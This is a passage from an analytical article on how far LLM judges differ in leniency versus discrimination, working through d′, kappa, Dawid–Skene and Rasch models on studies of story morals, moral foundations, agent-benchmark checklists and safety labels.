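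Cacioli found a similar complication with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it made the three small models less lenient toward their own answers, as a change of threshold would, but it also changed how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, partly because the answers themselves changed. Researchers who alter a prompt or a setting to align two judges therefore need to measure d′ or the area under the ROC curve before and after the change, as well as checking that the judges say yes at the same rate. Neither measure determines which threshold is correct. Researchers studying how often newspapers appeal to security, for example, still have to decide whether a passing mention of street lamps counts.

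## Two judges on the same texts, without a human reference

Researchers without reference labels can still compare two judges. Wu and Piper's April 2026 study of story morals is a good example because they suspected a threshold difference and published how often each judge found each value. Newer models have replaced their judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the same checks apply to any pair.

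### Story morals under two judges

Wu and Piper took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and translated every summary into all 14 languages. For each of the 196 resulting passages, three people from the matching region wrote down the moral of the story, which gave 588 human morals. GPT-4o and Gemini each wrote one moral per passage, or 392 in all. To keep AI-written text out of the human set, Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because they closely resembled a model's.

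The study tested whether models reproduce the variety of human readings and found that they did not. Human morals for the same story in different languages had an average similarity in meaning of 0.42, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o's. Readers nevertheless preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in a survey of about 2,100 choices. The value labels were meant to show which themes the models favored and which they left out.

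GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered yes or no for the ten Schwartz values on all 980 morals, including its own. They agreed on 85.3% of the labels, and Wu and Piper report a rank correlation of 0.867 between the judges' value frequencies. But Gemini answered yes far more often. GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9% of the human morals, while Gemini assigned none to only 4.8%. The figures for the models' morals were 2.6% and 0.1%.

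Wu and Piper suggest that the judges may differ in their "calibration thresholds", and in an appendix they attribute the differences more to thresholds than to rank order. They caution against treating either judge's labels as ground truth and use the labels only to compare people with models. Both judges labeled more values in the models' morals than in the human ones.

### Testing the threshold explanation

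The percentages in Wu and Piper's appendix allow a partial test of their explanation, though they did not run this test or make the calculations below. Across all 9,800 labels, GPT-4o labeled 10.9% yes and Gemini 25.9%. At those rates, agreement of 85.3% is less impressive than it sounds, since a judge that always labeled no would match GPT-4o on 89.1% of the labels. Cohen's kappa is about 0.53, roughly the highest value possible for judges with such different rates of yes labels.

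The direction of the disagreements favors a threshold difference. If the reported 85.3% agreement is even roughly right, GPT-4o almost never found a value where Gemini did not. The published figures cannot all describe the same set of labels, because 85.3% agreement means the judges disagreed on only 14.7% of labels, and a 15.0-point gap between their yes rates requires at least 15.0%. The figures would fit if Wu and Piper averaged the human, GPT-4o and Gemini morals with equal weight. The gap would then be 14.5 points, and GPT-4o would have said yes where Gemini said no on only about 0.1% of the labels.

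A single general threshold would also shift every value by about the same distance on the z scale. The table gives each judge's percentage of yes answers and the shift between the judges.

| Value | Human morals: GPT-4o judging | Human morals: Gemini judging | Shift (z) | GPT-4o's morals: GPT-4o judging | GPT-4o's morals: Gemini judging | Shift (z) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 17.3 | 65.1 | 1.33 | 44.9 | 73.0 | 0.74 |
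| Self-direction | 16.2 | 42.0 | 0.78 | 42.9 | 64.8 | 0.56 |
| Benevolence | 12.9 | 29.3 | 0.59 | 33.2 | 41.3 | 0.21 |
| Universalism | 13.9 | 25.5 | 0.43 | 29.1 | 39.8 | 0.29 |
| Conformity | 6.8 | 24.3 | 0.79 | 8.7 | 26.5 | 0.73 |
| Achievement | 3.6 | 14.3 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 17.3 | 1.11 |
| Stimulation | 5.3 | 12.6 | 0.47 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 0.32 |
| Tradition | 1.2 | 11.1 | 1.04 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.46 |
| Hedonism | 3.1 | 9.2 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0.82 |
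| Power | 2.7 | 7.3 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.12 |

For the human morals, the shift ranges from 0.43 for universalism to 1.33 for security. Sampling error on the common values is only about 0.1, so a single shift in threshold does not fit all the values. If every value had the median shift of 0.66, Gemini would find security in 39% of the human morals and universalism in 34%, but it found security in 65% and universalism in 26%.

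The judges may have had a separate threshold for each value, or they may have disagreed about what security covers. The codebook defines security broadly, as "safety, harmony, and stability of society, relationships, and self", and gives belonging as an example. A judge that counts harmony in relationships as security will find it in most novels, while one that looks for danger and protection will find it in far fewer. Other models also apply this label freely. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), which compares models with expert coders on ethnographic interviews, every model assigned security much more often than the experts did.

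Separate thresholds for each value cannot easily explain why the security shift also depends on who wrote the moral. The shift is 1.33 for human morals, 1.24 for Gemini's and 0.74 for GPT-4o's. If the judges differed only in their threshold for security, and the evidence were equally spread in each group, Gemini should have found security in 88.5% of GPT-4o's morals, but the actual figure was 73.0%. The difference is about four standard errors if the morals are treated as independent. That somewhat overstates the precision, because the morals come from only 14 stories.

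The threshold explanation could still hold if the evidence for security varied about 1.8 times as much in GPT-4o's morals as in human ones. That might happen if GPT-4o usually either stated a concern for security outright or left it out. Its morals are more alike than people's, which counts against this, though they could still vary a good deal from one story to another. Favoritism is another possible explanation, because the shift between the judges is smaller on GPT-4o's morals than on Gemini's for each of the five most common values. GPT-4o may have labeled its own morals generously, or Gemini may have done so with its own.

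### How the comparison between people and models changes

The choice of judge matters most for security. GPT-4o's morals express security 27.6 percentage points more often than human morals when GPT-4o is the judge, and 7.9 points more often when Gemini is. They also express it more often than Gemini's morals, by 20.9 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 2.6 with Gemini, so a researcher who used only one judge could report either a large difference between the models or almost none. Other gaps change less. GPT-4o's lead over people on universalism is 15.2 points under one judge and 14.3 under the other, and its lead on self-direction is 26.7 and 22.8.

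Comparing each model with people on ten values gives 20 contrasts, and three of them change sign depending on the judge: achievement for GPT-4o's morals, and stimulation and tradition for Gemini's. All three gaps are within about one and a half standard errors of zero under both judges, so chance could account for the reversals. Still, Wu and Piper list achievement among the values that models under-represent, but the models are slightly above people on achievement in three of the four comparisons (two models under two judges).

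The results for tradition show a drawback of using a strict judge. GPT-4o, the stricter of the two, found tradition in about seven of the 588 human morals and two of its own 196, so the two groups look alike. Gemini found it in 11.1% of the human morals and 3.1% of GPT-4o's, a gap of 8.0 points and more than four standard errors. If Gemini's extra labels are correct, GPT-4o missed a real difference because it found too few cases to compare. If they are loose associations, the difference may have little to do with tradition.

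Wu and Piper write that the order of the differences between people and models is consistent across judges. The two judges' rankings of the ten differences correlate at 0.77 for GPT-4o's morals, where security falls from first place to fourth, and at 0.86 for Gemini's. Their rankings of the raw value frequencies correlate more strongly, at 0.94 for the human morals, 0.92 for GPT-4o's and 0.95 for Gemini's. All three exceed the published 0.867, so that figure must come from another calculation.

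Two judges' value frequencies can correlate highly even when the judges disagree widely about individual texts. *STONIC* (2026), which presents a method for profiling the values in models' answers, found that automatic scorers' averages for each model correlated more strongly than their scores for individual answers. It therefore cautions that agreement on averages does not prove that the scores for individual answers are valid.

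### The examples of disagreement

Wu and Piper give one example of disagreement for each value. In nine of the ten, Gemini marked the value as present and GPT-4o did not. The exception is a moral about communication and cooperation between generations, which only GPT-4o marked for universalism. Universalism is also the value with the smallest shift in the human morals.

Wu and Piper read the examples as borderline texts that could evoke several values, and contrast them with the more explicit morals that both judges marked. Some of the examples fit that description. Gemini marked stimulation in a moral about finding true courage in overcoming adversity and protecting loved ones. The codebook defines stimulation as excitement, novelty and challenge, so there is a faint link. It is harder to see why Gemini marked tradition in "Internal conflict and division can lead to a civilization's ultimate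 downfall", which mentions neither customs nor religion. Gemini also marked hedonism in a warning against temptations that cloud the senses, so the judges may differ over whether a value counts when it appears in a warning. The values that both judges marked are not always explicit either. For example, both marked self-direction in "Even after everything, life goes on, and sometimes you need to move forward."

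Models tend to disagree more on difficult texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by whether two human coders had agreed on them, and found that models disagreed much more on the texts the human coders had disagreed on. Either different thresholds or different readings of the codebook would produce this pattern.

Two details of the study are unclear. First, the main text names GPT-4o as one of the judges, but the appendix says the labels came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model, using a method that Chen and colleagues had validated. Chen and colleagues mainly tested the method with GPT-4o-mini, so "o4-mini" may be a slip. Second, the study reports that Gemini found no value in 0.1% of the models' morals, but even one moral out of 392 is 0.26%. The published figure would fit one moral out of all 980.

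The missing evidence is how often both judges, only GPT-4o, only Gemini, or neither marked each value in each group of morals. These counts would fill 30 small tables, which anyone could compile because Wu and Piper have released their data and code. The table for security in the human morals matters most. If GPT-4o alone marked security in a substantial number of these morals, a threshold difference would not be enough to explain the disagreement. If it alone marked almost none, ruling out a narrower definition would require scores.

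Chen and colleagues obtained scores for most of their models from the probability the model gave to answering 1 instead of 0. With such scores, a researcher could lower GPT-4o's cut-off until it found security in 65.1% of the human morals and then check whether Gemini had marked the same ones. The scores would have to come from the original prompt, which covers all ten values at once, because the label for one value evidently depends in part on which other values the prompt includes. When Chen and colleagues labeled Reddit comments for moral foundations, prompting for all the foundations together instead of one at a time raised F1, a score that penalizes both missed texts and false positives, from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority.

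### A nearly pure threshold difference

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, November 2026) reports the full four counts for two judges. The benchmark does not concern values. AI agents attempt 75 tasks from real research projects, such as repairing a stalled training run, and a judge marks the results against a checklist of about 16 pass-or-fail items per task. To see how much the choice of judge matters, Lin, Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash mark the same work.

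| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| Total | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The judges agreed on 92.8% of the items, with a kappa of 0.717. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, Qwen passed an item that DeepSeek failed. The highest kappa possible at these pass rates is 0.77, so the difference in leniency accounts for much of the shortfall from perfect agreement. DeepSeek passed 67 items that Qwen failed, compared with about 972 expected if the judges had marked at random at the same rates. By Agresti's measure of association, the odds are about 207 to 1 that the judges agree on which of two items deserves the pass. Moving one judge's cut-off until the pass rates matched could remove up to 581 of the disagreements and would leave at least 134, or 1.4% of all items.

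The checklist probably helps the judges agree. Each item covers one requirement and states a decision rule and the evidence the judge needs, whereas the Schwartz codebook gives each value one line. The judges' thresholds are also closer together, about 0.26 apart on the z scale. But the table pools many checklist items, so a disagreement about what a few of them mean would hardly show in the totals. Lin and colleagues have no human labels for these items yet, so they cannot say whether DeepSeek is too strict or Qwen too lenient.

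The difference in strictness had little effect on how the agents ranked. On a subset of 20 tasks, the two judges' rankings of seven agents by share of items passed differed only in the order of one adjacent pair (a rank correlation of 0.964). GPT-6.1-Sol came first under both. Lin and colleagues also score agents by the share of tasks in which every item passes. This ranking was less stable, because a single extra fail from a strict judge is enough to fail a whole task. Across three pairs of judges, including the GLM-5.3 model that produced the official scores, the average correlation was 0.90 for complete tasks and 0.95 for items.

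### Safety judges that differ by criterion

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) compares six models as judges, and a general difference in leniency does not account for their disagreements. The models judged GPT-4o-mini's answers to 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether someone qualifies for a credit card, and to 56 requests concerning violence, crime and similar harms. Each judge gave every answer a yes or no on six criteria. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the six judges in English, with raw agreement in brackets.

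| Criterion | Regulated advice | Violence and crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is safe | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| It is helpful | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| It refuses the request | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| It gives enough warnings | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| It explains its decision | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| It is culturally sensitive | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

Raw agreement is highest for refusals of regulated advice, where the judges agreed on nearly every answer, but alpha is only 0.40. Hardly any of the answers were refusals, so a handful of labels decides the figure. In Telugu, raw agreement was 99.2% and alpha was 0.05. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that raw agreement can greatly overstate how reliable judges are, but with labels this lopsided a low alpha is weak evidence too. (The published French and Farsi figures for regulated advice are identical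 on all six criteria, which is probably a copying error.)

The low alpha for safety reflects a real split, and one judge caused most of it. Averaged over the six languages, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with each of the other five judges on only 45% of the safety labels for regulated advice. Those five agreed with one another on 93%, a figure calculated from the published averages. Haiku labeled most of these answers unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields at all. The prompt partly supports this, since its examples of unsafe content include advice in regulated fields where bad guidance can do harm. Haiku seems to have applied that example to the whole category, while the other judges mostly looked for faults in the particular answer.

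Haiku was not always strict. On requests about violence and crime, it agreed with the other judges about safety 90% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. On regulated advice, Cohere's Command-A labeled answers as having enough warnings more often than the other judges did. It agreed with them on 59% of those labels, while each of the others averaged at least 85% agreement. A separate threshold for each criterion and each type of request could reproduce this pattern, but that many thresholds could fit almost any result.

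Random variation does not fully explain the disagreement between judges either. When Haiku judged the same regulated advice in six languages, its safety labels had an alpha of 0.58 across languages. Across ten rewordings of each answer, alpha was 0.65. Both are far above the near-zero agreement between judges. The other judges were also consistent, but for some of them this is little evidence against random variation. GPT-4o-mini, for example, called every one of these answers safe in all six languages, which leaves alpha undefined.

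The judges also had to give a one-line reason for each label, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasons in English and Hindi. Gemini sometimes applied a criterion differently in the two languages. Cultural sensitivity, for example, could mean that the answer picked up cultural details from the request or that it avoided stereotypes. In another case, the answer predicted a woman's credit score in a single sentence, without a disclaimer. Gemini labeled the English version safe because it contained nothing harmful, and the Hindi version unsafe because it gave a definite verdict in a regulated field without context. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi label.

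## Judges against human coders of moral foundations

A researcher can calculate each judge's d′ and criterion when people have coded the same texts, but not from the labels of two judges alone. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared judges with human coders on three existing collections of texts coded for the five moral foundations. Twenty-three trained coders made 128,454 annotations of 33,686 tweets, and six made 61,226 annotations of 17,885 Reddit comments. For news, 654 crowd workers made 73,001 annotations of 54,867 short segments.

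The human coders often disagreed with each other. Two people who coded the same news segment gave the same answer on any one foundation only 67–72% of the time, a range calculated from the published PABAK scores. For tweets, the range was 76–86%.

The judges were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since replaced. The prompt named the foundations without defining them and told the judge to mark each one true if the text expressed moral values from it, so each judge applied its own threshold. On average, the judges missed 19.4% of the texts that carried a foundation, while people missed 52.7%. The judges' false positive rate was 16.1%, compared with 10.1% for people. Skorski and Landowska conclude that models typically rank among the best quarter of human coders and that people systematically under-detect moral content. Both conclusions depend on how the researchers decided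 which texts really carried a foundation.

### How the Dawid–Skene model infers labels

Skorski and Landowska inferred the true labels for each foundation separately, using a version of the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method for combining labels from coders who make errors at different rates. The model treats each text's true label as unknown and gives each coder *j* a true positive rate *H<sub>j</sub>* and a false positive rate *F<sub>j</sub>*. If the foundation's prevalence is π, the odds that a text carries it start at π ÷ (1 − π). Each yes from coder *j* multiplies the odds by *H<sub>j</sub>* ÷ *F<sub>j</sub>*, and each no multiplies them by (1 − *H<sub>j</sub>*) ÷ (1 − *F<sub>j</sub>*).

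Nobody knows the rates in advance, so the program estimates them from the same annotations. It adjusts the prevalence and all the coders' rates together, in small steps, until they make the observed annotations as probable as possible. A coder who often says yes where reliable coders say no gets a high false positive rate, and that coder's yes counts for less. The program also starts from a weak assumption that coders are right more often than wrong, because otherwise a solution in which every yes means no would fit the data equally well.

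In an invented example, 20% of texts carry a foundation, and each of three coders finds half of these texts and wrongly marks 5% of the others. If one coder says yes to a text and two say no, the odds that it carries the foundation are 0.25 × 10 × 0.53 × 0.53, or about 0.69, which is a probability of 41%. By majority vote, the label would be no. The model gives more weight to the lone yes because these coders often miss the foundation but rarely mark it by mistake.

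The method assumes that coders make their errors independently. If the trained coders had all learned to overlook the same faint appeals to loyalty, the model would classify those texts as containing no loyalty, and a judge's correct detections would count as false positives.

A more serious problem is how the study used the model. For each judge, Skorski and Landowska added the judge's labels to the human ones, as if it were one more coder, and then inferred the true labels from the whole set. Each judge's labels therefore shifted the reference used to score it toward its own answers. In the invented example, adding a judge that finds 90% of the texts with the foundation and wrongly marks 20% of the others would raise the probability that the text has the foundation from 41% to 76% if the judge labels it yes, and lower it to 8% if the judge labels it no.

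The effect is strongest in the news collection, where segments average only 1.3 human annotations each, so at least two thirds of them have just one. Using the published error rates for loyalty, and again assuming that 20% of segments carry it, a segment that one person marked no and DeepSeek marked yes would have a 53% chance of carrying loyalty, so DeepSeek's answer would outweigh the person's. Inferring the labels from the human annotations alone before scoring the judge would remove this advantage.

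### Fairness in tweets and loyalty in news

Skorski and Landowska published error rates for every judge, foundation and collection, but did not calculate d′ or c. The last three columns below are calculated from their error rates for fairness in tweets. The final column gives the share of tweets each coder would label as expressing fairness if the true share were 10%.

| Coder | Missed | False positives | d′ | c | Reported share |
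| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.3% | 25.8% | 1.97 | −0.34 | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.8% | 11.5% | 1.95 | 0.23 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.6% | 8.7% | 1.92 | 0.40 | 15% |
| Average person | 43.5% | 6.2% | 1.70 | 0.69 | 11% |

The three judges separate tweets about fairness from other tweets almost equally well and differ almost entirely in threshold. If Claude's threshold were raised until its false positive rate matched DeepSeek's, Claude would miss about 27% of the fairness tweets, close to DeepSeek's 28.6%. At the models' actual thresholds, Claude labels tweets as fairness twice as often as DeepSeek, and about seven in ten of Claude's fairness labels are false, compared with about half of DeepSeek's. The average person comes closest to the true share of fairness tweets, but only because the misses and false positives nearly cancel out.

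Two judges with equal d′ may still differ in more than their thresholds, since they can make equally many mistakes on different tweets. Checking this requires the number of texts that only the stricter judge marked, which is missing here, as it was for the story morals.

On loyalty in news, however, Claude was worse than DeepSeek at telling segments that carried the foundation from those that did not. Claude missed 44.9% of the loyalty segments and had a false positive rate of 10.6%, which gives a d′ of 1.38. DeepSeek missed 16.8%, with a false positive rate of 13.0% and a d′ of 2.09. Changing the threshold would not bring Claude to DeepSeek's level, because Claude would need a false positive rate of about 34% to find as many of the loyalty segments. Claude may understand loyalty differently from the crowd workers, or it may have trouble recognizing it in short pieces of news. These rates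 are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, and part of the gap may come from the reference, which was fitted separately for each judge.

In 11 of the 15 comparisons between Claude and DeepSeek (five foundations in each of three collections), d′ differs by less than 0.25, so differences in discrimination are usually small. But even the match in d′ for fairness did not extend to Reddit comments, where Claude's was 1.77 and DeepSeek's 1.26. The differences in threshold are less consistent. Claude was more lenient than DeepSeek on all five foundations in tweets, but DeepSeek was more lenient on three of them in news, including authority. Claude's criterion for authority was −0.19 in tweets and 0.24 in news, while DeepSeek's was 0.27 in tweets and −0.01 in news. It would therefore be a mistake to use a judge's leniency on tweets to correct its counts in news.

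### Three ways to combine human labels

In July 2025, a month before *Beyond Human Judgment*, the same two researchers, Skórski and Landowska, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* reported "systematic under-detection of moral content" on the same tweets and Reddit comments, and again tested Claude Sonnet 4 among other models. The main change between the two papers was in the reference. The earlier study counted a foundation as present if any human coder had marked it. The table compares Claude's results on tweets under the two references, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

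| Foundation | Any coder: missed | Any coder: false positives | d′ | Inferred: missed | Inferred: false positives | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | 58.3% | 13.9% | 0.88 | 14.7% | 25.3% | 1.71 |
| Care | 25.4% | 33.9% | 1.08 | 7.2% | 35.8% | 1.82 |
| Fairness | 32.2% | 19.7% | 1.31 | 9.3% | 25.8% | 1.97 |
| Loyalty | 67.6% | 8.3% | 0.93 | 20.1% | 18.7% | 1.73 |
| Sanctity | 64.6% | 9.5% | 0.94 | 7.8% | 12.2% | 2.58 |

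Under the any-coder rule, every stray yes becomes a true label, and a judge that doesn't repeat it is marked as missing one. A majority rule often excludes real cases, because cautious coders leave them with only one or two votes. Suppose that fairness is present in 10% of tweets and that four people code each tweet independently, with the average human error rates for fairness given above. The any-coder rule would then put the share of fairness tweets at 30%, and a rule requiring three of the four votes would put it at 4%. Claude would label 32% of tweets as fairness, which is about right by the first rule but almost eight times as many as the second rule gives. DeepSeek, at 15%, would be under-labeling by the first rule, with half as many as it should have, and over-labeling by the second, with more than three times as many.

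Studies that use the coders' majority vote as the reference tend to find that models give too many positive labels, as Becker and colleagues did with German moralizations. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) also used majority votes when they compared GPT-4 with older models on the Reddit comments in *Large Language Models meet moral values*. They first dropped comments that some coders had called non-moral and others had given a foundation, along with comments that only one person had coded or that coders felt unsure about. This left 5,594 of the 10,717 comments on everyday life and US politics. The filtering makes the reference more reliable, but it removes many of the faint cases on which a lenient and a strict judge would disagree.

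Between the two studies by Skorski and Landowska, the reference changed, but Claude must also have applied the loyalty label more often. The published precision and recall imply that it marked loyalty in about 16% of tweets in the earlier study, while in the later one its false positive rate alone was 18.7%. The wording of the prompt is a likely cause. In the earlier study, a longer prompt that told models to catch more cases raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's false positive rate for any moral content on Reddit from 37% to 79% and cut its misses from 18% to 2%, but d′ rose only from 1.22 to 1.30. A more lenient prompt could explain some of the drop in misses in the table, though probably not the large rise in d′. That rise more likely came from the removal of stray human labels and the presence of Claude's own labels in the second reference.

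Skórski and Landowska had another reason to think the threshold was not the whole problem. They trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the human labels and plotted its ROC curve. The large models' results fell below the curve, so DeBERTa found more cases at the same false positive rate. On tweets, the area under its curve was between 0.87 and 0.91 for the five foundations. When they trained it on a different collection and tested it on the tweets, the area fell to between 0.71 and 0.81. Under the bell-curve assumption, those lower areas correspond to a d′ between 0.80 and 1.25, about the same as Claude's under the any-coder rule. Most of DeBERTa's advantage thus came from learning how these particular coders used the labels. Claude and the coders seem to have read the foundations somewhat differently, but the experiment doesn't show whose reading was better.

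### What averaging does to the human figures

On average, people missed 52.7% of texts and had a false positive rate of 10.1%, which gives a d′ of 1.21 and a criterion of 0.67. The judges' averages give a d′ of 1.85 and a criterion of 0.06. Taken at face value, people were stricter than the models and worse at telling the texts apart. With a criterion as lenient as the models', people would have missed about 29% instead of 52.7%, but their false positive rate would have been 25%. The difference in threshold would then account for about two thirds of the gap in missed texts.

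The human d′ is too low, however, because it comes from rates averaged over many coders. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 2. The lenient one finds 98% of the cases and wrongly marks half of the other texts, while the strict one finds half of the cases and wrongly marks 2% of the others. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28, although neither person discriminates that badly. If coders' thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, averaging their rates gives

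apparent d′ = true d′ ÷ √(1 + σ²)

For averaging alone to lower human d′ from the models' 1.85 to 1.21, the standard deviation of the coders' thresholds (σ) would have to be about 1.2. Some ordinary coders would then find 85% of the cases and others 10%. Untrained crowd workers might differ that much, but trained coders using the same manual probably would not. Averaging therefore explains some of the apparent human deficit, but probably not all of it. Calculating d′ for each coder before averaging would give a fairer comparison.

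The rankings also depend on coders' thresholds, because Skorski and Landowska ranked coders by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of cases found and the share of other texts correctly left unmarked. For a given d′, this measure is highest when the threshold lies midway between the two groups of texts. Both people in the example score 74%, while a coder with the same d′ and a middle threshold scores 84%. A judge can therefore outrank people who distinguish the two groups just as well but say yes less readily.

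The judges did much less well on the simpler question of whether a text had any moral content. On Reddit, Claude was right 74% of the time, DeepSeek 68% and Llama 62%, against 75% for the average person. Lenient judges lose more accuracy here, since one false positive among the five foundations makes a neutral comment count as moral. DeepSeek and Llama each ranked at the 14th percentile, which means last of seven, because Reddit had only six human coders. Likewise, the 100th percentile, which all three judges reached for care, means that each did better than six people.

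### Texts that no human had marked

To test whether people miss moral content, Skorski and Landowska selected posts in which a model had found substantially more of it than the human coders had. An independent expert judged the model correct in most cases. This supports the claim that some of the models' apparent false positives are moral content that the human coders missed.

The expert's review is weak support for the larger claim that people miss more than models do. The expert saw only posts that the model had marked and people had not, and so could not find the model's misses. The paper gives the number of posts only in its supplementary material, and the "majority" on which the expert agreed with the model could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. If it was just over half, the expert judged almost half of the model's extra labels wrong.

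The published examples suggest that the answer also depends on which label one checks. One Reddit comment condemns a therapist for a breach of confidence and calls it "immoral and extremely disrespectful". The human coders found nothing moral in that comment, which is hard to understand, and Claude was surely right to mark something. But Claude marked all five foundations, and it justified sanctity by saying that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. Another comment asks why the owner of a stolen cat has not called the police, and Claude marked authority because the writer appeals to the police. A coder who takes authority to mean respect for hierarchy would see only practical advice here. Claude's reasoning resembles the errors on German texts, where a word such as "duty" was enough to trigger the label, and a higher threshold may not fix this kind of error.

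*Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?*, an account of the study on the website of Landowska's university, Kozminski, describes false positives as excessive sensitivity "at worst" and misses as the dangerous mistake. That may be reasonable for a moderator who can review what a system flags, but it doesn't suit a researcher who counts labels. If 10% of texts truly expressed fairness, Claude's few misses would lower its estimate of that share by about one percentage point, while its false positives would raise it by 23.

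### Newer judges

Skorski and Landowska also tested GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, on the news segments. It was less accurate than the three older judges on every foundation, with balanced accuracy between 62% and 78%, and it ranked near the middle of the human coders on authority, loyalty and sanctity. They did not publish its two error rates, so it is unclear whether the model was stricter or labeled the segments differently for some other reason.

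Tests of the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. *Less Is Moral* (September 2026) compares CHARM, a model trained to detect moral foundations, with other trained models and with prompted LLMs. CHARM performed more consistently across tweets, Reddit comments and news, though the prompted LLMs did better on some collections. But the prompted baselines were a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the prompting method of Chen and colleagues, so the results provide little evidence about current frontier judges.

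Language models look worse when measured by agreement with people than they do in the rankings. In *EMONA* (2024), which codes the moral content of events in news articles, GPT-4 agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with one another, especially on which of ten moral categories applied. A model with this result could still rank high for accuracy. If people share a strict threshold, they will agree with one another more than with a lenient judge, even one that discriminates better than they do.

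Scores help to separate the two possibilities, because a uniform difference in leniency does not affect a rank correlation. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), two of the study's authors and five LLMs used the same written rubric to score moral foundations from −2 to +2 in 40 cases, with difficult cases deliberately over-represented. For authority, the rank correlation between the two people was 0.73, but between their average and the models' median it was only 0.20. For care, the figures were 0.98 and 0.65. The two people had no practice round to agree on a reading of the rubric, though as colleagues they may already have shared one. The exact values are uncertain because there were few cases and many tied scores, particularly for proportionality, on which the two people gave almost identical scores throughout. The models' median was still within one point of the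 people's average in 78–88% of cases for the four foundations, so the size of the differences alone does not show how differently people and models ordered the cases.

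## Rating-scale models that estimate how strict each judge is

Scores on a scale carry more information than yes-or-no answers, but a low score may still come either from a text that expresses the value weakly or from a strict judge. Rasch models estimate how strongly each text expresses the value and how strict each judge is at the same time. Examination boards adopted the many-facet version, which John Linacre published in 1989, because different examiners mark different students' essays and some are harsher than others. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to language models.

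### The many-facet Rasch model

Suppose judge *j* rates text *n* on item *i*, which is one question in a questionnaire, and chooses among ordered responses numbered *k*. The model describes the choice between each response and the one just below it:

log(*p<sub>k</sub>* ÷ *p<sub>k−1</sub>*) = θ<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub>

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge picks the higher response. On the right, θ is the text's score, for example how hateful it is. δ is the item's difficulty, which is higher for a question about calls for violence than for one about disrespect, because a text must be more hateful before judges agree with the item. α is the judge's severity. τ is the threshold for the response, since a text must be more hateful for a judge to choose "strongly agree" than "agree". All four terms are on one scale, measured in logits.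 Severity corresponds to the criterion in signal detection theory, but it is on the same scale as the texts.

In an invented case, a comment has a score of 1.0 and the item "This comment is insulting" has a difficulty of 0.5. The thresholds for "neither", "agree" and "strongly agree" are −1, 0 and 1. A lenient judge has a severity of −1 and a strict judge a severity of +1. For the lenient judge, the log-odds of "strongly agree" over "agree" are 1.0 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. For the strict judge they are 1.0 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5. Working through the other steps gives these probabilities:

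| | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judge | 0.6% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 57.0% |
| Strict judge | 25.8% | 42.6% | 25.8% | 5.8% |

The lenient judge will most likely strongly agree that the comment is insulting, and the strict judge will most likely choose "neither", although the comment's score is the same for both. Because the judges differ by two logits, the lenient judge's odds of choosing a response over the one just below it are about 7.4 times the strict judge's. The model assumes that this ratio is the same for every comment, item and response.

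As with V-Dem's country experts, raters' severities are comparable only if the raters share some of the texts. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, built this overlap into the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, which 11,143 crowd workers in the United States rated on ten items. The items range from sentiment and respect to whether the comment calls for killing a large group of people. About four people rated each comment, and every worker's batch also included six comments from a shared reference set, spread from mild to extreme. These overlaps connect all the workers in one network. Kennedy and colleagues argue that once the model has removed differences in severity, agreement between raters is no longer needed to test the data's quality.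 That is reasonable if raters differ mainly in severity, but less so if they understand the items differently.

### Nine language models on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters* (August 2026), Sachdeva and Boudol gave the corpus's ten items to nine language models. They first fitted the Rasch model to the human ratings. They then anchored the language models to the human scale by holding the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the human values and estimating only the models' severities and response thresholds. Without an anchor, the zero point would depend on the language models, and a panel of uniformly lenient judges would look normal.

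The severities come from 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. The last column, calculated from the severities, compares each model's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring responses with those of a rater with zero severity.

| Judge | Severity | Odds compared with severity 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.5 |
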